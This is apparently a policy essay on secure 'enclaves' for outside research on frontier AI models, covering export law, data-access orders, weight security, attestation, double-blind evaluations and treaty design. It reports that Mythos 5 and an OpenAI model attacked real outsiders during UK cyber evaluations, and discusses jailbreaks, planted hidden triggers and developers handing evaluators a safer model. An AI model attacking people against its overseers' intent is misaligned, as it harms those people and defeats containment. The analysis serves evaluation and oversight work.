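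The same rule restricts chips for data centres that supply companies based in China with computing power above the equivalent of roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than a few visiting researchers would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a loophole, since a company barred from buying a chip could otherwise rent one abroad. The rule puts a condition on shipping the chips, which is probably easier to defend in court than treating remote use itself as an export, as Lutnick's June order does.

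### What a standing licence could secure

An obvious remedy is for the home state to give permission in advance, through a licence that covers every researcher the international body admits. The host agreement could refer to this licence. The 26 June exemption is a small precedent, because Commerce cleared whole organizations along with their foreign employees instead of examining people one by one.

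The licence would save a lot of time. It could list the nationalities that may enter and describe the models by type, so that it also covers next year's model. It could also set conditions the enclave would want anyway, such as exit searches and logs. Export law normally gives companies this kind of predictability. Fiona Phillips, a British lawyer, told SC Media UK that chip controls generally set out the restrictions beforehand, so businesses can plan around them, whereas the June order came with little notice.

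The enclave would have much less protection if the United States changed its mind. Under Commerce Department regulations, the US government can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice, and most licences expire after four years anyway. A host agreement between the body and Switzerland can't change that, because the United States isn't a party to it. The University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts. For an enclave, this would mean a treaty that the home state also signs.

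Such a treaty could require notice, reasons and consultation before any suspension, and let researchers finish the experiments they had started. It could also limit the grounds for suspension, for example to evidence of a leak. But the United States would probably insist on a general exception for its national security, as most states do. Congress can also override a treaty's effect in American law by passing a later statute. Even the spaceport treaty with Britain, a close ally, leaves the United States free to revoke the export licence for a rocket already on British soil.

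A licence permits a developer to supply a model but doesn't oblige it to. The White House got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 without changing any licence, and it could get a developer to restrict an enclave's access in the same way, even if the enclave's licence were still valid. The body therefore needs a separate promise from the developer to deliver each new model by a certain date, with a penalty large enough to deter a breach.

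A copy of the weights inside the building would keep the research going for a while after a suspension. However, the June order also covered reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so under a similar order the body would break American rules whenever it gave somebody new access to its copy. If the body were in Geneva, it might decide to ignore those rules, and Washington would then have to consider using its other tools against the body.

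### Orders to hand over data

The home state can also demand data held by the enclave's suppliers. In December 2013 an American judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to fetch them and won in an appeals court in 2016. Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires companies that are subject to American jurisdiction and store or carry other people's data to hand over the data they control, wherever it is.

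Suppose the researchers in Geneva keep their notes and saved activations in an American cloud company's Zurich data centre. Federal agents investigating a leak could serve a warrant on the company in the United States and would not need to enter the Swiss building. The body's archives would be protected only if the United States recognized them as inviolable, as it does for the UN by treaty and for other organizations by executive order.

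The developer's logs of what the researchers typed are even easier to get, because prosecutors or a congressional committee can subpoena them.

These powers have limits. A warrant requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime, so the Act doesn't let officials search a foreign laboratory's files at will. The provider can also ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia do. It can do this only if the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States. Since August 2026, European Union authorities have also been able to order companies that offer services in the Union to produce electronic evidence wherever they store it.

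No supplier can promise that its home government will never obtain its customers' data. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he couldn't, and added that this had never happened.

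The practical defence is for the body to encrypt its notes and keep the keys. The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' files, so the cloud company could hand over only encrypted files. This works for notes, but not for a model that the researchers are using on the developer's servers.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

If the US government objects to an international organization's actions, it can go further and forbid Americans to deal with the organization's staff. The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and genocide. The United States has never joined the court, whose premises are inviolable under its agreement with the Netherlands. In November 2024 the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive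 order that allowed sanctions against the court's officials, beginning with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

Such sanctions freeze a person's assets in the United States and bar Americans and American companies from providing the person with money, goods or services. By the end of 2025 the United States had imposed them on eight judges and three prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France.

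In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as an organization, and had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". It is rather unclear from this who closed the mailbox. Either way, the prosecutor lost his email because of an order signed in Washington, even though he worked in an inviolable building in the Netherlands.

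Microsoft also tried to reassure its European customers in general by promising in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions this promise when discussing the June order. The promise is worth having, but a company usually has to obey an order while it litigates, and Anthropic cut off its customers within hours.

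Reuters reported in September 2025 that Washington was considering sanctions on the whole court, and that the court had prepared by paying its staff's salaries for the rest of the year in advance. The next month it emerged that, as a further precaution, the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

An enclave set up to study Claude couldn't protect itself by switching to another product, as a court can with its word processor. If the US government sanctioned the enclave's director, perhaps because she had admitted researchers from a hostile state, an American developer would have to stop providing services to her. Its lawyers might well advise it to stop dealing with the enclave altogether as a precaution. American researchers would face the same risk, although in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine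 blocked the government, on free-speech grounds, from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates.

The comparison with the International Criminal Court is limited. The United States regards the court as a threat to its soldiers and to an ally, and had already sanctioned an earlier prosecutor in 2020. A laboratory that studies AI safety with American companies' consent would have to do something unusual to attract the same hostility. Sensible founders would also recruit American members or partners who could speak up for it.

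### China's controls

A Chinese developer in the enclave would also remain subject to Chinese law. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added technology for recommending content to individual users, which gave it a say in whether the app's algorithm could go to an American buyer. The catalogue also restricts some AI interface technology, including technology for understanding what users say. It doesn't clearly cover the weights of a large language model, but an official who wanted to stop an export could try to argue that one of these entries applies.

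China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, contains something close to the American idea of a deemed export. It covers controlled items that leave the country and those that Chinese citizens or organizations provide to foreigners. A Chinese engineer who explained a controlled technology to a Swiss colleague in Beijing could need a licence.

A company that moves abroad may still be subject to its home state's export controls. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded by Chinese entrepreneurs and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced at the end of that year that it would buy Manus. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports.

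Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. The fine can reach five million yuan, about $700,000, and officials can close the business in serious cases. If an enclave in Shanghai kept its access logs locally and a leak led to a trial in California, the operator would need that approval to send the logs. An American company that received a subpoena for them could be punished in China for complying or in the United States for refusing.

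An enclave matters less for Chinese models than for American ones, because many of the best Chinese models have open weights. A researcher in Nairobi can download such a model and study its internals at home. China could restrict future releases, though, and researchers would then need a Chinese licence to do the same work on those models.

### The home state's case and the case for independence

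The American government has good reasons to want control. The original Mythos model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated network attack devised by Britain's AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A government that learns of such an ability wants time to repair its own systems before foreigners get the model, which is the reason a senior official gave for the September request, according to Stan. Mistakes about weights are also unusually serious, because Commerce can lift a needless export ban two weeks later but can't get a copied model back.

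Developers had helped make this argument. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Foreign test sites can cause harm too. In July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an evaluation run by the British institute. A home state could reasonably object to being responsible for a dangerous model in a laboratory whose safety it can't inspect. But the institute also investigated the incident and published what it found. Järviniemi and colleagues discovered that the model often went ahead even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. That finding came from testers outside the home state, and developers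 everywhere can use it.

The strongest argument for independence is how the United States used its power. RUSI accepts that giving different groups different levels of access can be reasonable, but objects that nobody outside government can see the criteria. Under a June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the US government previews before other partners. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, requests access under a published statute. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the repeated reversals and points out that the order also shut out people who defend the computer networks of America's partners.

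Anthropic itself agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted this done through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. An enclave would fit fairly easily into such a process. Its researchers are few, their names are known in advance, and guards search them on the way out, so the government could approve them individually without cutting off millions of ordinary users. The June order treated a vetted British tester the same as an anonymous customer, which is hard to justify on security grounds.

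Some Europeans have concluded that they shouldn't depend on access to foreign models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe's best cyber capability as something that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can take away. They want mid-sized countries to pool their money, electricity and researchers to build frontier models together. The members would then own the weights, and no outside state could tell them whom to give access. But Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing power, and most of the advanced chips it would need to catch up also come under American export law.

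## Whom each party must trust at each site

American export law would apply to an enclave at any of the three sites, so with an American developer, the parties would have to trust the United States wherever the enclave is. The site does affect whom else they have to trust. The developer is concerned about theft, the researchers about interference, and a foreign government reading the findings about fabrication.

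The table lists the people who could break each promise. It assumes that an enclave in the developer's building would leave the weights on the developer's machines, and that a government site or international premises would hold a copy of the weights.

| Promise | Developer's premises | Host government's site | International premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | Researchers; the developer's staff | Researchers; the host's technicians and intelligence service | Researchers; the body's staff; the host's intelligence service |
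| The model studied is the real one | The developer | The developer at delivery; the host's technicians afterwards | The developer at delivery; the body's technicians afterwards |
| The researchers' questions stay secret | The developer; home-state officials with a subpoena | The host's technicians and intelligence service | The body's staff and any government they report to |
| The researchers may publish | The developer | The host; the developer, through its contract | Member governments; the developer, through its contract |
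| Access continues | The developer; its home state | The host; the developer; its home state | The developer; its home state; the host; member governments |

If the developer supplies only a connection to its own servers, it can also see the questions and swap the model at the other two sites, and it can end access at any time.

### The weights and the know-how

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories, four of which concern the secrecy of the weights. Model theft means someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers. Accidental exposure covers mistakes such as a badly configured storage folder. In a credential compromise, a thief uses an authorised person's login. Access persistence means a login still works after the visit ends.

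Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. They call the ratings, which come partly from workshops and consultations with experts, indicative. A guarded room should reduce the danger from stolen logins, because the thief would also have to get past the guards, but it protects less against an authorised visitor.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for the technical controls, such as logins that expire automatically, and make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for most of the procedural ones. This division works in the developer's own building, but on a government site the host's technicians would have to cancel the logins, and the developer would have trouble checking that they had.

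The fifth category is capability reconstruction, in which somebody learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model without taking any weights. The research institute RAND has identified 44 ways to attack such "algorithmic insights" and set out a separate framework for protecting them. The enclave's location makes little difference to this risk, since researchers will remember what they learned when they leave any of the three sites. The developer has to trust each researcher and, to some extent, her next employer.

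The model itself may also be a danger. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave but concentrate on risks that people cause. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in cyber tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. On 1 October 2026 the institute described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Evidently, a government site with vetted staff can fail to contain a model it is testing. An enclave with no outside connection would avoid most of this danger.

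### The real model and the secret questions

A developer could give the researchers a safer model than the one it sells. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout. If a government site or an international body holds a copy of the model, the developer loses that control after delivery, which is an advantage over using the developer's own premises. But the developer could still have delivered a different model from the one it sells.

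Comparing hashes can show whether the evaluated copy matches the model that customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one chip could hash the weights and code during the evaluation and another could do the same during ordinary use. Each chip would sign its result, and an outsider would check that the two matched. A cruder check, repeating some of the tests through the public service and comparing the results, would catch a careless swap but probably not a careful one.

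The sixth category, model manipulation, covers people who alter the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, but researchers need it for fine-tuning. The developer can protect its customers by never taking a file back from the enclave. Researchers also need protection from one another, because an altered copy could mislead the next visitor. The operators should load a clean copy for each project and check its hash.

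None of the seven categories covers a developer that spies on its examiners. Bucknall and colleagues explain that if a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, and that a developer who knows only how the answers will be scored can still improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. Some questions, such as those about weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

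There is a reasonable case for letting the developer watch. After an early audit by the organization now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give auditors much of this help by providing better access and documentation. This seems right for most tests, although the engineers who built a model will always know things that aren't in the documentation.

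A foreign government's questions may be intelligence secrets. A list of the attacks it wants to test would show an American company, and perhaps the American government, which of its own systems the foreign government considers weak. An ally might accept that, but a rival probably wouldn't, and the rival would have similar doubts about a site run by a close American ally.

### Publication and continued access

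The seventh category is the jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. Findings about jailbreaks help both the public and criminals, so someone has to decide when to release them. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours. They also recommend coordinated disclosure, which usually gives a company time to fix a fault before anyone publishes it.

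Prompt notice to the developer is sensible at every site, but it shouldn't let the developer veto publication. An enclave agreement could let the developer delay a paper for 90 days, after which an arbitrator would have to approve any further delay. On a government site, the agreement would have to bind the host too, because the host could classify the paper. On international premises, a member government might press the director to drop an embarrassing finding about a company in its country.

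The developer wants protection against access that lasts too long, while the researchers want protection against losing access too early. Hurel and colleagues address the first concern by recommending expiry clauses and a checklist for ending each visit. On the second, Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers can withdraw from voluntary evaluations without penalty. They add that a badly written legal duty to admit evaluators could favor the evaluators too much and put the model's security at risk.

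International premises help protect the enclave from a host that wants to close it, but not from the developer or its home state, both of which appear in every cell of the table's last row.

### When a developer would agree

A simple model shows how these risks might affect a developer's choice. Let *p* be the probability of a leak that the enclave adds over the whole agreement, *L* the developer's loss from a leak, and *V* the value to the developer of having its model examined at that site. The developer accepts the site if

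*p* × *L* < *V*

The value *V* could include gaining customers' trust, entering a foreign market, or avoiding a fine. It is probably higher at an independent site, because outsiders will believe the findings more readily. The added risk is probably higher there too, because more people can reach the weights.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an examination is worth $10 million to the developer in its own building and adds a 0.1% chance of a leak. On a government site it is worth $40 million and adds 0.5%. In international premises it is worth $60 million and adds 1.5%. The table shows *V* − *pL*, the developer's net gain, for four sizes of loss.

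| Loss from a leak | Developer's premises | Government site | International premises | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | +$9 million | +$35 million | +$45 million | International premises |
| $5 billion | +$5 million | +$15 million | −$15 million | Government site |
| $9 billion | +$1 million | −$5 million | −$75 million | Developer's premises |
| $20 billion | −$10 million | −$60 million | −$240 million | No enclave |

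With these numbers, the developer prefers international premises for losses below $2 billion, a government site up to $7.5 billion, and its own building up to $10 billion. A retired model might belong in the top row and a new frontier model near the bottom, so the same company could sensibly send the retired model to Geneva and keep the new one at home.

The developer's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the developer would suffer only part of the harm. A home state that counted the rest might forbid a site that the developer would accept. For the same reason, compensating the developer for a leak would make it more willing to take part without making the public any safer.

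Nobody can measure *p* well, because no enclave has operated yet. The largest loss the developer will risk is *V* divided by *p*, so doubling the estimate of *p* halves that loss. A company that might not survive a leak would want a larger safety margin than this formula gives.

### Why a rival state calculates differently

A rival state doesn't bear the developer's loss if the weights are stolen. It might even gain if its own spies took them, though it would have reason to fear a leak to terrorists or a third country. It mainly wants to get an answer it can believe from a lawful enclave while revealing few of its own secrets.

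Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reliable answer about an American model is worth $100 million to a rival government. The government sees only a 10% chance of getting one in the developer's building, so a visit there is worth $10 million. If its questions would reveal secrets worth $20 million, it stays away. If it sees a 70% chance on international premises, and its questions there would reveal secrets worth only $5 million, the visit is worth a net $65 million.

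The site the rival prefers is the one the developer considers riskiest. If a model's leak would cost $5 billion, the developer rejects international premises and the rival rejects the developer's building. Both might accept a government site in a country they trust, but few such countries have the necessary computers and guards.

Security measures could lead the developer and the rival to agree on international premises. If the measures cut the added risk there from 1.5% to 0.5%, the developer would gain $35 million even with a $5 billion loss at stake, and would prefer that site to the other two. The measures would also have to convince the rival that nobody had tampered with the results.

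### How attestation works

Attestation lets a person check what software a distant computer is running before sending it anything secret. As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a signature from a genuine chip.

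When the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. The user compares them with the hashes she expects, which she can get by building the same software from its public source code. She also sends a fresh number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can replay an old one. If everything matches, she sends her data into the hardware enclave, which encrypts its memory.

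The method works for two parties who distrust each other. Both examine the program and check that the hardware enclave is running it. Then one sends in a model and the other sends in test questions. The program releases only the results the parties agreed to release.

They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds unless the manufacturer and the company that runs the computers collude, or the chip's secrets leak. That may satisfy a British charity testing an American model, but a Chinese government laboratory would be relying on American chip companies, which answer to the US government, the one it most suspects.

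### The British and Anthropic trial

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried the method with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. Both sides approved all the code, and the test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

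The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that a government body and a company could jointly approve a computation and have a chip enforce their agreement. It couldn't show whether either would trust the method with real secrets, because neither had supplied any.

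Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code but not its questions. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, also note that in OpenMined's deployments up to then, the model's owner could refuse any research question. The chip can prove that nobody ran unapproved code, but it can't make a company approve an unwelcome experiment. Beers and Toner suggest laws that would require companies to accept important research.

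### The double-blind evaluations of Gemini

Evaluations with real secrets followed two years later. Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

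AVERI used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the benchmarking group MLCommons, none of which any model had ever processed. Singapore's institute used its own private set of questions on harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

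These evaluations proved more than the 2024 trial because both sides risked something they wanted to protect. But Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the organizations involved, acknowledge shortcuts. Removing Google's proprietary code from the software that ran the model would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, so they couldn't check its hash.

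Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the cloud provider and part of the checking process. AVERI was content with that, and there is no sign that Google abused its position. A rival state would want someone else in at least two of those roles.

### How far this is from white-box research

Both trials used a test the parties had agreed on in advance. White-box research is more exploratory. A researcher looks at activations, notices something odd and writes a new experiment ten minutes later. If each experiment took as long to approve as the one in 2024, approving twenty would take about nine hours of meetings.

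The results of white-box research are also harder to release. A white-box researcher needs activations and gradients, some of which may help a thief reconstruct the model, whereas an evaluator who asks a chatbot about weapons needs only answers that customers could see anyway. Trask and colleagues themselves say that many evaluators need direct access to the weights for work such as probing activations and steering a model's internal representations.

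Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini evaluations used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 25 such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that protected computing on these chips didn't yet extend to jobs spread over several of them. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters as their next goal. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the chips in a cluster might reveal how a model works.

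Current chips may also fail against the strongest attackers. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia didn't design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. For research that involves fine-tuning or a model's internals, they think inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust may be better than a purely technical solution. The case for an enclave is similar, because it would rely on guards and laws for protection that the chip can't provide.

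*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for small computer clusters that rival states can physically secure together. It lists them, along with tamper-proof server cases, among the things engineers still have to build. Both sides could guard such a cluster from its first day, so neither would have to rely on a chip that the other might have altered in the factory.

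*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing internally. It would expose only a few functions, such as answering a question. Engineers could perhaps add a function for reading activations, but each added function would give attackers another way in.

Developers have commercial reasons to work on this too, because customers want to send confidential data to a model without exposing it. Anthropic has published design principles for systems that protect the users' data, the model or both. An enclave could benefit from that work without paying for it.

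### Splitting the keys

If the enclave stores an encrypted copy of the weights, no single party needs to hold the key. In the simplest method, one party gets a random number as long as the key, and the other gets the result of combining that number with the key bit by bit. Recovering the key takes both shares, and neither share alone reveals anything about the key.

Splitting the key so that both shares are needed stops the host's technicians from loading the model without the developer. It also lets either party end the research by withholding its share. With a different method, any two of three parties can recover the key, so the body and a neutral bank, for example, could keep the enclave running after the developer withdrew. Researchers would like that, but the developer would have given up its last control over the copy and would probably want a more valuable examination in return.

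Splitting the key doesn't protect a running model, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. The split key therefore works best with a hardware enclave and guards from both sides.

### One-way links and RAND's design

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. An optical version has a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, so nothing can be sent back. An enclave could bring in software and questions through a diode without creating a way out for the weights.

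Results also need a way out, preferably a separate and very slow line. At a kilobyte a second, sending out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than four years, and a model with a trillion weights about 63 years. The same line could carry about 86 megabytes a day, which is enough for papers and charts but also for a description of the developer's training methods, so somebody would still have to read what goes out.

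RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines diodes with strict partitions between the parts of a data centre. It also calls for mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between those parts work as intended. The design aims for Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) defines as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology.

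The design is for running a finished model and depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. White-box researchers would accept the limited connections, but they change their software all the time. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

An enclave could use the same partitions. The weights would be kept in one part with software that rarely changes, and the researchers would write their tools in another. Their programs could request particular activations or a fine-tuning run, but couldn't read the weights file directly. This would suit many experiments but hinder others, such as looking for patterns in the weights themselves. For those, the researchers might have to work under escort in the part that holds the weights.

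### A reading room beside the developer's machines

The parties can also divide the roles between sites. In one arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and an international body runs the reading room, chooses the researchers and supplies their workstations. The reading room, perhaps on another floor of the same building, would resemble the European inspectors' laboratory inside the La Hague nuclear plant.

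Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. The body could be that intermediary. It would check the model's hash, tell the researchers whether they had the right version, and review their results before anything left the room. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, because the developer would have to give up some control and everyone would have to believe that the intermediary was unbiased.

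The developer's machines would still process the questions. To keep the questions secret, the machines could encrypt their logs with a key split between the developer and the body, so that neither could read the logs alone. The two would combine their parts of the key only after signs of a leak. Both would need to inspect the logging software, since a hidden second log would expose the questions.

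The agreement could include these clauses:

- **Entry.** The body issues the badges. The developer sees the names two weeks ahead and can object only on security grounds, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Its engineers enter under escort. The agreement presumes consent for firefighters in an emergency, and for police and an independent examiner after a large unexplained transfer of data.
- **Waiver.** Visiting researchers have no immunity. The director must lift a staff member's immunity within two days of receiving good evidence of theft. If she certifies that the act was official, the developer can ask an arbitrator to overrule her.
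- **Licences.** The home state issues a standing licence for the researchers' nationalities and for future models, and promises notice before suspending it. The developer pays a penalty if it cuts off access without a legal order.
- **Destruction.** At the end, the body deletes saved activations but keeps its notes and findings. The developer deletes the logs of the researchers' questions and every version of the model they fine-tuned. An independent examiner watches, and both sides keep the hashes so that they can recognise an exact copy if one appears later.

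The penalty wouldn't help against an order like the one of June 2026. But it would make obeying an informal White House request more expensive, so the government might have to issue an order that somebody could challenge.

This arrangement does well in the acceptance model. Suppose the body's presence raised the value of an examination in the developer's building from $10 million to $30 million, while the added risk stayed at 0.1%. The developer would then accept the enclave if the potential loss were below $30 billion, up from $10 billion. A rival state would also find the results more credible, though it would still send its researchers to the developer's country.

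### Matching rooms in several states

The parties could instead build identical rooms in several countries, such as the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Singapore. If each room held a copy of the weights, no single host could stop the research. Researchers in Geneva could repeat an experiment first run in London and compare hashes as well as results. If a host tampered with its copy to make the model appear harmless, it would have to explain why the other rooms got different results.

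More copies also mean more chances of a leak. If each of four rooms carried an independent 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. If a leak caused a $5 billion loss, the expected loss would rise from $25 million with one room to about $100 million with four. The rooms could instead connect to a single copy, but whoever controlled it could close all of them at once.

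Rival states might prefer to swap models, placing an American model in a room in China and a Chinese model in a room in the United States, with guards from both countries in each. Either government would hesitate to shut out the other's researchers, because its own would quickly lose their access in return. The threat of retaliation works only if both models are secret and roughly equal in value. As long as the best Chinese models have open weights, China has little to withhold.

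The treaty would need a common rule on entry. A host could refuse to admit a researcher to its own room, but would have to give its reasons and couldn't stop her from using another host's room. Each host would also let inspectors from the other hosts visit at short notice to check the locks, the logs and the number of drives.

Visitors would have no immunity here either, and the director's duty to waive staff immunity would apply in every room. The state where a leak happened would prosecute first. If it hadn't brought a case within 90 days, the developer's home state could take over, and the other hosts would have to hand over evidence.

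The licence would have to cover both the shipment of weights to each country and every researcher who might see them there. The home state could agree to treat the rooms separately, so that a suspicion about the Singapore room didn't automatically close the London one. It could also allow a suspended room to keep its encrypted copy while the two governments talked, as long as nobody used it. Keeping the copy there would be easier to accept if the developer held one of the shares needed to decrypt it.

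To destroy copies reliably, the treaty needs a register of every drive from the day it arrives. When a host leaves or the treaty ends, the key holders would first destroy their shares for that room, which makes the stored weights unreadable within minutes. Witnesses from two other hosts would then watch the staff clear the machines' memory and shred the drives, and the developer would get a signed list within 30 days. Destroying the registered drives doesn't prove that nobody made another copy, so the duty not to use the weights or pass them on has to outlast the treaty.
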